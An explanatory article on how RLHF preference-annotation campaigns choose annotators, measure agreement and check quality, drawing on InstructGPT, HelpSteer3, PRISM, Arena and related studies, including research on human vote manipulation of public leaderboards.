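# Collecting human feedback on language model outputs at scale: who annotates, how much each person labels, and when they may skip

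## What a preference-annotation campaign collects

In preference annotation, people read two or more responses that a language model has written to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train language models and to compare finished ones. The best-known application is a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training takes thousands of comparisons, so developers collect them in organised campaigns, in which a group of annotators follows written instructions to compare responses to a stock of prompts.

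An item is one prompt and the responses that an annotator compares. A judgment is one annotator's recorded answer on one item, and the annotator pool is everyone who may give judgments in the campaign. Whoever runs a campaign must decide who may join the pool, how many items one person may label, how many people label each item, and whether an annotator may skip an item without saying why. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, surveyed landmark papers on RLHF and found that technical reports often give partial or implicit reasons for these decisions, or none at all. According to Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, last revised in September 2026, nobody has yet released an open model together with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it.

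### From one prompt to a training signal

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed two datasets, including MultiPref, which has about 10,000 response pairs. One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. The first response lists factors to consider, beginning with style, and is 356 words long. The second says in 53 words that the choice depends on personal preference. Four annotators compared the responses in each MultiPref pair. Each annotator picked one or called a tie, and marked whether the preferred response was slightly or significantly better.

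In a campaign for training, the responses usually come from the model under development or a close relative, since a reward model works best on text similar to its training data. Each prompt can also have more than two responses. For InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained with RLHF, annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each ranking produced 6 to 36. Comparisons from the same prompt were strongly correlated. The reward model overfitted in a single pass when the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset as separate examples, so the team kept each prompt's comparisons together as one training example.

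A judgment covers only the texts in front of the annotator, whereas training needs a score for any text that the language model might produce. The reward model fills this gap. It is usually a language model with a new output layer that returns a single number, r, for a prompt and a response. Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, under which the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

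$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose the long necklace answer scores 1.2 and the short one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the formula gives 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 0.69. The reward model therefore predicts that 69 of 100 judgments would favour the long answer. Adding the same constant to both scores leaves the prediction unchanged, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

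Training fits the reward model to the recorded choices by adjusting the network to lower the average loss over all judgments. The loss on one judgment is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the response the annotator chose. In the example, it is 0.37 if the annotator picked the long answer and 1.17 if she picked the short one. This is logistic regression on score differences. If 100 people judged the necklace item and 69 of them chose the long answer, the best-fitting difference would again be 0.80, or ln(69/31), because the score difference is the log odds of the preference. When an item has only one judgment, there is no proportion to match, and the network can learn one only from similar items that other annotators judged differently.

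In the last step, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards responses with higher scores. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, need the same human judgments but train the language model on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

The Bradley–Terry formula has a term for each response but no term for the annotator who chose between them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects among the model's assumptions and adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. A standard reward model cannot correct for an unusual annotator pool, or for one annotator who labeled a great deal of the data, because nothing in its training data identifies either. Any correction must come from how the campaign collects or weights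 judgments.

### Where people still judge in 2026

Most of the feedback that language models receive is now automated. For mathematics and code, developers use verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking the final answer or running tests. For open-ended text, they often use language models as graders, which compare two responses or score one response against a written list of criteria called a rubric. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgment costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a judgment from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the report on a family of open reward models, gives a lower estimate for human judgments of 10 to 70 cents per pair, although some of its annotators were authors who worked unpaid.

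Human judgments are still used in preference training. Academic experiments tend to find that AI preferences perform about as well, but the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and Lambert concedes that nobody outside them knows how they balance the two. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy with little systematic bias, while AI feedback has less noise and more systematic bias. No experiment he cites settles whether this practitioner's summary holds across all domains. Some research pipelines send difficult items to people and the rest to an AI grader. In evaluation, automated graders do much of the scoring, while people still build the benchmarks and set the reference answers. Public sites such as Arena also collect votes from visitors who compare two models' responses. If this division of labour persists, the items that reach human annotators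 will probably be harder and more contested than those in the early campaigns.

### Items, annotators and the cells between them

The dataset that comes out of a campaign is easiest to picture as a table with one row per item and one column per annotator. Each cell holds a judgment or stays empty. A toy campaign with five items and four annotators might look like this:

| Item | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 | Judgments on the item |
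|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | – | B | – | 2 |
| 2 | B | – | – | – | 1 |
| 3 | A | A | – | – | 2 |
| 4 | – | B | – | – | 1 |
| 5 | A | – | – | A | 2 |
| Judgments by the annotator | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Let N be the number of items, k the average number of judgments per item, J the number of annotators and m the average number of judgments per annotator. Adding up the rows and adding up the columns must give the same total, T:

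$$N \times k = J \times m = T$$

In the toy case, five annotators averaging 1.6 judgments each give 8 judgments in total, as do four items with two judgments each. The filled share of the table is k/J, the number of judgments per item divided by the number of annotators. This is 40 per cent in the toy case and far less in a large campaign. MultiPref has 10,000 items with four judgments each, which makes 40,000 judgments. If 200 people had supplied them, each would have given 200 on average, and 98 per cent of the cells would be empty.

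By contrast, fewer than 20 annotators in Skywork's campaign produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgments a week for roughly nine months. If they kept up that pace, they made about 80,000 to 120,000 judgments in total, an average of at least 4,000 per person. Averages can hide large differences between annotators. In the toy table, one annotator supplies half of all judgments, and *Coupled Confusion Correction* (2023), a paper on learning from crowdsourced labels, observes that a significant proportion of annotators contribute very few.

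For a fixed T, moving from one judgment per item to two halves the number of items, and halving the number of judgments per person doubles the number of people the campaign must find. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) examines how best to divide a budget between the number of annotators and the judgments each one gives, since more judgments from the same few people cannot remove the error that comes from having so few.

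Each of the four design choices affects a different part of the table. The rule on who may take part determines which columns exist. A cap on the number of judgments accepted from each annotator limits the column totals, and the number of people per item sets the row totals. Permission to skip changes what the empty cells mean. *Improving Label Quality by Jointly Modeling Items and Annotators* (2021) describes a table of this kind, with a zero wherever an annotator gave no label, and assumes that every annotator could label any item if asked. This assumption is harmless when software assigns items at random and people answer every item they get. When people may skip, some cells are empty because of the item's content and who saw it. Unless the platform logs each skip, later users of the data cannot distinguish these cells from those for items the annotator never saw.

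### Measuring agreement

Measuring agreement requires at least two judgments on the same item, so a campaign that collects one judgment per item has no agreement rate. For two annotators, the rate is the share of items judged by both on which they give the same answer. When the number of judgments varies between items, *Sparse Probability of Agreement* (2022) computes the chance that two randomly drawn judgments of an item match, then averages over items. An item with four judgments split three to one has six possible pairs of annotators, of which three agree, so its agreement is 0.5. An even split gives one third.

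Some agreement arises by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it by comparing the observed agreement, p(o), with the agreement p(e) that would arise if each annotator kept to his or her overall habits but answered without regard to the item:

$$\kappa = \frac{p(o) - p(e)}{1 - p(e)}$$

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. Take 100 items that two annotators both judged:

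| | Second annotator: left | Second annotator: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: left | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First annotator: right | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 75 of the 100 items, so the observed agreement, p(o), is 0.75. They would both choose the left response by chance with probability 0.60 × 0.55 and the right one with probability 0.40 × 0.45, so the expected agreement, p(e), is 0.51. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51), or about 0.49.

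Kappa depends on how the analyst codes the answers. Suppose the analyst recodes the same 100 items as "longer" and "shorter", and finds that both annotators chose the longer response on 70 items and the shorter on 5. They split on the other 25, with the first annotator choosing the longer response on 15. Agreement is still 75 per cent. But the new coding treats agreement from a shared preference for length as chance agreement, which rises to 0.71 because both annotators usually chose the longer response. Kappa therefore drops to 0.14.

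Published figures show moderate agreement between annotators. In the InstructGPT campaign, the annotators who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time, and a second group who produced none agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. If chance agreement was about one half, as it would be with randomly placed responses and no ties, these rates correspond to kappas near 0.45 and 0.55. Zhang and colleagues report kappas of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs from NVIDIA. These cannot be compared directly with the InstructGPT figures because they are weighted kappas, which penalise small differences on a graded scale less than large ones.

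Whether a low kappa is a problem depends on the annotators' role. Coyne argues that agreement is a sensible check when annotators stand in for the system's designers or report on matters of fact, because in both cases there is something for them to converge on. It is a poor check when they represent a population whose members want different things, since a high kappa might then only mean that the annotator pool is narrow.

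### Why annotators disagree

Two annotators may differ because one was careless, because the item allows more than one reading, or because they have different tastes or values. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) mainly distinguishes noise, which comes from inattention, unclear guidelines and error, from signal, which comes from beliefs and experience. Better instructions can fix unclear guidelines but help less with unclear prompts, since real users write them and a language model has to answer them. In one HelpSteer2 item, the user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a kind of database program. One response described the server's strengths and the other imitated its command line, and either is a fair reading of the request.

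Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how common each cause of disagreement is. After they set aside items on which every annotator saw a tie or only a slight difference, annotators still preferred opposite responses on 39 per cent of all pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these items and assigned causes, often several to one item. Verbosity, as in the necklace item, played a part in 38 per cent of the MultiPref disagreements and 44 per cent of those in HelpSteer2. Underspecified prompts contributed to 20 and 22 per cent, and errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, to 14 and 24 per cent. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference and that little of it comes from annotator error.

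That conclusion is plausible for style, but the method probably underestimates carelessness. A researcher who reads a pair afterward can nearly always find some difference between the responses, and can't tell from the text whether an annotator clicked at random. The scheme also has no category for inattentive annotators. The researchers agreed only moderately with each other on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

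The table also offers evidence about why annotators disagree. If an annotator is careless, their column should differ from the others on all kinds of items. If an item is ambiguous, its row should show disagreement among people who otherwise agree. If annotators differ in taste, the same people should take the same side whenever a similar choice recurs, such as between a long answer and a short one. These patterns can mislead. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), who also argue in *Position* that some judgments reflect no preference at all, point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both will label consistently, so their disagreement will look like a difference in values even though it comes from the wording of the question.

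A reward model fitted in the usual way does not distinguish items that divided annotators from items they agreed on. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out items. The models predicted about equally decisive preferences for both kinds of item, even when trained on every individual judgment instead of the majority vote. Finding out why annotators disagreed therefore requires the individual judgments, which campaigns often do not publish. Both datasets were originally released with combined labels only, and the public version of HelpSteer2 left out the samples with high disagreement.

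## Who may annotate: open, screened and representative pools

Campaigns choose annotators in four main ways, and many combine them. Under open access, anyone who meets minimal conditions, such as being an adult who reads the language, may annotate without a selection test. A screened contractor team consists of hired workers who have passed the campaign's test. Domain specialists qualify through their education or work outside the campaign, such as a chemistry degree or a programming job. A balanced sample fills quotas so that its mix of ages, genders or ethnic groups matches that of a chosen population.

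### One item, four pools

Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One response offers comfort through the user's faith, and the other says that healing takes time, without mentioning religion. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* to show that two groups of users can want opposite things from a chatbot. The four pools would also judge these responses differently.

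With open access, the result depends on who takes part. The secular response will probably win if most visitors are secular programmers and lose if a church newsletter carries the link. With a screened team, the result depends largely on the screening test. If the researchers prefer the secular response and admit people who agree with them on similar items, they will turn away some people who prefer the other response. The team may then agree strongly, partly because the test excluded people who would have disagreed.

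A bereavement counsellor, as a domain specialist, could spot advice that might hurt a grieving person, but she wouldn't know from her training whether a particular user believes in God. A balanced sample would roughly match the split in religious belief in its population, as long as the people who accept the work resemble those who don't. The campaign's organisers still have to choose the population, and a sample matched to India may split differently from one matched to France.

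The ranking of the pools changes if the user asks about the right dose of a medicine. A pharmacist is then the best judge, while a balanced sample would measure how common the public's mistakes are. So the right pool depends on the item and on why the campaign counts people's judgments.

### Three reasons to count a judgment

Coyne distinguishes three reasons: extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, annotators apply the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time to judge, and the designers may overrule any answer they think is wrong. This calls for a screened team, chosen by testing candidates against the designers' labels and dropping those who diverge too far. Demographic balance plays no role, and Coyne expects such a pool to lean towards people who resemble the designers.

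When designers treat annotators' judgments as evidence, those judgments give them a reason to change their minds. The campaign needs specialists for questions of fact, such as the dose of a medicine. To learn what a community finds offensive or helpful, it needs either a balanced sample or people who are unusually good at judging what others think. The choice is harder for questions about harm. Coyne draws on the view that people in an affected group often foresee harms that outsiders miss. On that view, the pool needs a wide range of people, but its makeup need not match each group's share of the population.

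Under the authority model, annotators get to decide because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. He says the campaign must select them at random or so that they represent the public, and the designers must consent to their authority. A balanced sample comes closest to meeting the first condition, but however representative it is, the second isn't met if the designers remain free to ignore the result.

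None of these reasons requires open access. Learning about a community's preferences comes closest, since nobody needs a qualification to have a preference, but it also requires the right mix of people, which open access does not guarantee. The case for open access therefore has to rest on practical benefits, such as low cost, speed and, its supporters would say, diversity.

Coyne also warns against combining the reasons carelessly. A campaign that seeks the public's view undermines itself if it then removes annotators who disagree with the designers. He proposes separate pipelines for separate qualities. For example, the designers could judge tone by their own taste, specialists could judge factual accuracy, and a representative body could judge politically contested questions. This is sensible when the qualities can be judged separately, but many items mix them, and each additional pool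 adds recruitment costs.

### What OpenAI's screening did

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates and hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked model responses by quality. The researchers compared both sets of answers with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers used this last question as a substitute for hiring by demographic criteria, which they could not do for legal reasons. They made the final choice subjectively, with soft cutoffs of 75 per cent agreement and a writing score of 6.

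A cutoff of this kind sorts people more accurately when the test is longer. If the ranking test has 50 comparisons, a candidate needs 38 matches to reach 75 per cent. Someone who would agree with the researchers on 72 per cent of all items passes about one time in three, and someone who would agree on 80 per cent fails about one time in five. With 200 comparisons, the weaker candidate still passes 19 per cent of the time, but the stronger one fails only 3 per cent of the time. A short test therefore turns away many good annotators, so it is reasonable to treat the cutoff as soft.

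OpenAI then hired a second group from the same vendors to check whether its model had learned only the first group's preferences. These held-out annotators took no screening test, yet they agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 ± 1.5 per cent for the screened team. If these margins are 95 per cent intervals, like the paper's error bars, the gap is probably not due to chance.

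The result shows that workers from these vendors could reach a normal level of agreement without passing the test. It is weak evidence against screening, because nobody assigned workers to the two groups at random. The test also selected for agreement with the researchers, alertness to sensitive content and good writing, which the two rates do not measure. Annotators can agree with one another just because they all like long answers.

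The two groups may also have judged different items. The held-out group produced no training data, so its judgments came from evaluating models. Responses from a strong and a weak model are easier to tell apart than two responses from the same strong model. The held-out group was also not an open pool, because its members already worked through the vendors that supplied the screened team. The comparison therefore doesn't show what would happen if OpenAI let anyone annotate.

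Two other checks suggest that the screened team's tastes were not limited to its members. The held-out annotators preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened ones. The researchers also split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the group left out almost as accurately (69.6 per cent) as those of the groups they had trained on (72.4 per cent). But all five groups came from OpenAI's own workforce, so the experiment could not detect a taste that they all shared.

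Nineteen labelers answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22 per cent of the respondents and Americans 17 per cent. About three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Ouyang and colleagues write that they are aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the labelers', and they do not claim that this group represents humanity. They kept the team small so that they could communicate closely with its members. This is why Coyne classes the campaign as extension. He adds that the questions about sensitive speech fit this class badly, because they draw on knowledge that the researchers may lack.

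### What Anthropic did instead

For its 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic had crowdworkers converse with a language model and choose between its responses. According to Coyne, Anthropic selected the workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations and did not filter them by agreement or label quality, apart from banning a few whose work was very poor. It also let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The company hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would work as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

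Anthropic's researchers later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers' and found that the two matched about 63 per cent of the time. This figure is better compared with how often researchers agree among themselves than with InstructGPT's 72.6 per cent, which measures agreement between annotators. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time, give or take 4 points. If two people would agree half the time by chance, those researchers were 23 points above chance and Anthropic's crowdworkers were 13 points above. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the crowdworkers' above-chance agreement with researchers was a little over half of what researchers could have expected from one another.

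This lack of agreement would be a poor result for a campaign that hired annotators to extend the designers' views. It is harder to interpret if the campaign wanted independent opinions, because it could reflect carelessness or a real difference in taste. Vetting people on their writing does not settle which, since a good writer can supply interesting prompts and still choose between responses in a hurry.

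### Who joined the recent pools, and who did not

*Skywork-Reward-V2* used fewer than 20 trained annotators, the smallest pool among the recent campaigns. Its protocol gives separate guidance for each type of task and for objective and controversial items. Annotators must check facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They may consult AI assistants but must make the final decision themselves.

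The annotators also influence the labels on pairs they never judged, because the team's automated graders are given similar human-labelled pairs as examples when they label a new one. This stage of the project gathered about a million pairs, and a later, fully automatic stage brought the total to 26 million. The resulting reward models led seven benchmarks in 2025, which is good evidence that a small trained team can teach a model to recognise correct and well-made answers. However, such a pool leaves out nearly everyone, and any taste its members share can spread to millions of pairs that no person checked.

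NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 is a much larger campaign with specialist pools. For Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions judged more than 40,000 items. Scale AI recruited for the general, science and coding items, and a company called Translated recruited for the multilingual ones. The entry bar and the location of the annotators varied with the kind of item:

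| Items | Extra entry requirement | Largest groups of annotators by location |
|---|---|---|
| General | None | United States 57.3%, United Kingdom 16.9%, Canada 10.8% |
| Science and engineering | A degree in a relevant subject | United States 58.9%, United Kingdom 17.0%, Canada 10.2% |
| Code | Work experience in software engineering | United States 25.3%, India 19.9%, Egypt 15.4% |
| Multilingual | Fluency in the language | China 12.9%, South Korea 7.1%, Taiwan 6.0% |

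Annotators came from 77 countries, but they were unevenly distributed. For the general items, about 89 per cent were in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Ireland, and about one in a thousand were in Africa. The 13 languages of the multilingual items did not include Hindi or Arabic, so the Egyptians who made up 15 per cent of the coding pool could not judge responses in their own language.

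Wang and colleagues attribute part of the dataset's high agreement to strict recruitment, but their figures do not isolate its effect. The weighted kappa is 0.894 for science items, which required annotators to have a degree, and 0.896 for general items. The team calculated both values after removing the most discordant judgments on each item, and the two sets of items may differ in difficulty.

The choice of recruiter may also matter. Scale AI's annotators mostly gave firm preferences, while Translated's gave mild ones far more often. Wang and colleagues suggest that one company may train its annotators to state firm preferences, though they also note that the multilingual prompts came from an older and possibly easier source.

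Meta's Community Alignment dataset, released by Zhang, Milli and colleagues, contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators living in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The team balanced the sample in each country on age, gender and ethnicity. The pool includes no one living in Africa or East Asia.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, aimed for more countries with fewer people in each. They recruited 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid study participants. Two samples of about 300 people each, one in the United Kingdom and one in the United States, matched simplified census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, the team ran 33 national studies with quotas to give each region a similar share. Participants filled in a survey about themselves,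 talked to language models on topics of their choice and rated the answers.

The PRISM pool still leaned towards white, Western and educated people. It included only people who could write English, which excludes most of the world's population, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards English-speaking crowdworkers.

OpenAssistant and Arena placed the fewest restrictions on who could annotate. OpenAssistant, which released its data in April 2023, relied on volunteers. Wang and colleagues identify the limited checks on these volunteers as one source of low-quality data. They also note that OpenAssistant was the only general preference dataset with more than one language before HelpSteer3, so open recruitment brought in speakers whom paid campaigns had not recruited. Zhang, Milli and colleagues still classify its annotators as unrepresentative. Unpaid work leaves out people who have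 no spare time or no interest in helping to build a chatbot.

In 2024, Kirk and colleagues described the visitors who vote on Arena as a narrow community, drawn from a site where developers share AI demonstrations and interested mostly in coding and other practical tasks. The pool therefore left out people who do not follow AI closely. Kirk and colleagues list Arena's votes among the datasets that lack information on contributors' backgrounds, so nobody can tell how many people were missing or correct for their absence.

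### Whether different people judge differently

The choice of annotators matters because different groups can prefer different responses. Kirk and colleagues ranked 21 models on the ratings of different groups. PaLM 2, a Google model, fell four places when they counted only participants in the United States. A small Llama model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this movement is noise. The same analysis found that random samples of 100 people barely separated the top ten models, and a single region in a dataset of 1,500 people has not many more participants than such a sample.

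The group differences could also come from what people chose to talk about. Kirk and colleagues partly ruled this out by looking at near-identical prompts. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants had all asked whether God exists. People still rated the responses differently when the question was the same.

A second experiment tested who benefits from the choice of pool. The researchers drew a panel at random, used its ratings to pick one model for everybody, and measured how much the rest of the population liked that model. They repeated this many times with different kinds of panels. Representative panels of 100 made fewer bad choices than representative panels of 10 or 20. In the American data, the models chosen by all-male panels suited the population less well than those chosen by representative panels.

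More surprisingly, the choices of all-white panels appeared to suit the American population slightly better on average than those of representative panels, but non-white participants were worse off. A developer who wants to maximise average satisfaction may see no problem with such a pool, but it is harder to accept for one who appeals to authority or to evidence about what each community wants.

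Zhang, Milli and colleagues also found wide differences within countries. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the five Community Alignment countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts in a local language, with four responses to each. The researchers had written or edited three of the four to express different values, such as tradition versus secular reasoning, or personal freedom versus economic and physical security. In every country, most people were near the middle of both scales, but a substantial share held each combination of values.

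The survey probably overstates how often people would disagree in an ordinary annotation campaign, because the responses were designed to divide them. But it shows that nationality poorly predicts an individual's preferences. Adding a sixth country may bring less variety than recruiting more kinds of people in the first five.

### Does open access bring diversity?

The argument for open access as a source of diversity has four premises:

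1. If anyone may join, people of many backgrounds will.
2. People of different backgrounds judge responses differently.
3. The items give them a chance to express those differences.
4. Judgments that contain the differences produce a model that serves more people.

The PRISM and YouGov results support the claim that annotators' backgrounds and values affect their judgments, at least on contested topics. The weakest premise is that an open pool attracts a varied group of annotators, because people choose whether to join, and their reasons for joining are often related to their tastes.

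Return to the user who is struggling with a loss. Suppose half the population is religious, and that 70 per cent of religious people prefer the faith-based response, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. Across the population, 40 per cent prefer it. If only a fifth of the people who join an open pool are religious, the pool will put the figure at 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 10, or 22 per cent. In general, the error from a skewed pool is

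$$\text{error} = \sum_g (s_g - \pi_g)\, p_g$$

where s is a group's share of the pool, π its share of the population and p the proportion of the group that prefers the response. Here the error is −18 percentage points.

The number of annotators does not appear in the formula. An open pool of 10,000 people would give an estimate of 22 per cent with a margin of error of less than one point, but the true figure is 40 per cent. A balanced sample of 100 would have a margin of about ten points around the true figure, and its estimate would usually be closer. A reward model trained on the open pool's judgments would learn a lead of 1.27 for the secular response, while the population's preferences imply a lead of 0.41.

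Organisers can correct the error afterwards if they know which annotators are religious. Counting each religious annotator's judgment 2.5 times and everyone else's 0.625 times restores the 50–50 split. This works only if the religious people who joined have similar preferences to those who didn't. If they are unusually secular in taste and only 40 per cent of them prefer the faith-based response, the correction raises the overall figure from 16 to 25 per cent, still well short of the true figure of 40 per cent. Balanced samples have the same weakness, because quotas fix the size of each group but not who within it volunteers.

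Language excludes people before a project selects its annotators, because someone who cannot read the instructions will not annotate even if sign-up is open. Over 96 per cent of the InstructGPT data was in English, and PRISM required English. OpenAssistant is the best counterexample, since its volunteers worked in many languages. But it needed prompts and contributors in those languages, and dropping the entrance test would not have been enough.

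Pay also affects who takes part, and unpaid work selects for enthusiasts. PRISM paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or about £10.50 per person. The same hourly rate is poor pay in some countries and very good pay in others, so it attracts different kinds of people in each.

Open admission can also hurt annotators. If a platform admits everyone, more people compete for the same work and spend unpaid time looking for it. Wang and colleagues report that Translated restricts new sign-ups partly for this reason. A campaign that pays fairly and has a fixed budget cannot offer unlimited work, so it may eventually have to stop accepting new annotators.

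A platform's existing membership also limits who can annotate. Outside the United Kingdom and the United States, Prolific's workers are concentrated in Europe and North America. Kirk and colleagues set national quotas because the most active workforces would have dominated a single study open to everyone. Much of PRISM's geographical range therefore comes from restricting who could enter.

Recruitment channels seem to shape a pool at least as much as the presence of a screening test. Among the InstructGPT labelers who answered the survey, Filipinos and Bangladeshis outnumbered Americans by more than two to one. HelpSteer3's general annotators were mostly American and British, even though they had 6,400 colleagues across the wider project.

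Even a varied pool of annotators needs responses on which its members can disagree. Zhang, Milli and colleagues gave everyday prompts to 21 language models and found that, in English, the answers almost without exception favoured secular and self-expressive values. In 60 to 80 per cent of cases, none of a model's four responses expressed traditional values, or none expressed a concern for security. A religious annotator shown two secular condolence messages can choose the better written one but can't express a preference for a religious message.

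The researchers then tried to teach models these values from PRISM's prompts and responses, but standard training methods largely failed despite the variety of PRISM's participants. When the researchers told a single model to write four responses with diverse values, the share of response sets with a traditional option rose from 15 to 60 per cent, and training worked much better. Changing the responses may therefore do more to capture differences in values than enlarging the annotator pool.

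A diverse pool of annotators can lead to a better compromise, but it cannot give each group the model it wants unless the developer records who made each judgment and trains for those differences. A standard reward model is trained without that information, so when annotators disagree, it learns either a compromise or the larger group's preference. In PRISM's American sample, the most popular model was a participant's first choice only 45 per cent of the time, even though participants saw at most four models at once.

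Open access is therefore best treated as a cheap way to find annotators, some of whom paid vendors would never reach. To get a diverse pool this way, organizers have to ask people about their background, track which groups are missing and recruit them directly. Kirk and colleagues warn of privacy risks even though they let participants decline any demographic question and replaced their names with codes. Self-reported backgrounds are also reliable only if people answer honestly, and an open pool attracts some people who lie about themselves or paste in machine-written work.

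## Checking the work of an open pool

Some people in an open pool click without reading, some hold several accounts and some let a language model answer for them. Public comparison sites also attract people who vote to promote a particular model. Organisers mostly rely on qualification tasks, test questions, time limits, agreement filters and manual review. Each check also excludes honest annotators, and an agreement filter can distort the data more than the careless work it removes would.

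### Careless, duplicate and machine-made work

Researchers usually delete careless annotators' answers, so it is hard to say how common such annotators are. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and found only two that still held known spammers' answers in a usable form. In DICES-350, a set of safety ratings, the original researchers had marked 19 of 123 annotators (15 per cent) as spammers. In a survey of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks, the figure was 40 of 207 (19 per cent). Both datasets date from 2023, and the researchers who marked the spammers may have misjudged some of them.

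Platform seems to matter a great deal. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and MTurk in July and August 2025, with about 50 participants on each. Based on copy-and-paste logs and participants' own answers about whether they had used a language model, 8 per cent of the Prolific group and 84 per cent of the MTurk group appeared to have used one. On MTurk, 41 per cent of participants also had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. A few people may have been running many accounts, although honest participants on a shared network would look the same.

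These rates do not carry over directly to preference annotation, because the survey asked for written answers. Choosing a response takes one click, so an annotator has less to gain from asking a model, but the organiser also has no pasted text to find. The survey was also done before browser agents that can fill in a whole form by themselves were widely available. Xu and Malkin later tested three such agents and found that they often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on how the agents' makers train them.

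*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowds, and 44 had seen answers written by a language model. The share was 60 per cent among those with more than five years' experience, so newer researchers may be missing some cases. Most of the 44 had spotted the answers by their writing style, which is not possible in a campaign that collects only clicks.

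When annotators secretly use a model to label, a campaign pays human prices for judgments it could have bought cheaply from a machine. It also loses what Lambert sees as the main advantage of human data, that its errors are less systematic. The problem might not show up in agreement figures. Xu and Malkin found that suspected model-written answers resembled one another more than human ones did. If the same is true of choices between responses, agreement will rise as more annotators use a model.

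### Organised voting

Paid annotators seldom care which model wins, but a visitor to a public comparison site may work for one of the developers. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used more than 100,000 real Arena votes on 55 models to simulate how far dishonest participation could shift a ranking. Many models could gain two or three places if fewer than 2 per cent of the votes were dishonest. Each form of manipulation could lift some models by 15 to 20 places, and combining them could lift one by as many as 45. The simulations do not show that anyone has rigged a ranking.

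*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) similarly estimates that fewer than 1,000 votes would move a leading model by one place. Models near the bottom are easier to move because they usually have fewer votes, so each new vote counts for more. The lowest-ranked model in the analysis needed 381 votes to climb four places, while the model in fifth place needed 3,127.

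A ranking can also be fragile when everyone votes honestly. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes work by researchers at MIT and IBM who searched for the votes with the most influence on first place. Removing two of 57,477 votes changed the leader, though the two models that swapped places were both versions of GPT-4 and were almost tied. A narrow lead on such a site is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better. For MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions and expert annotators, the researchers had to remove 92 of 3,355 judgments, or 2.7 per cent, to change the leader. They attribute the difference to MT-bench's design.

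### Qualification tasks

Before annotators produce any data, a qualification task screens out those who misunderstand the instructions or cannot do the work. Passing it is weak evidence that someone will work carefully a month later, or that the same person will still be using the account.

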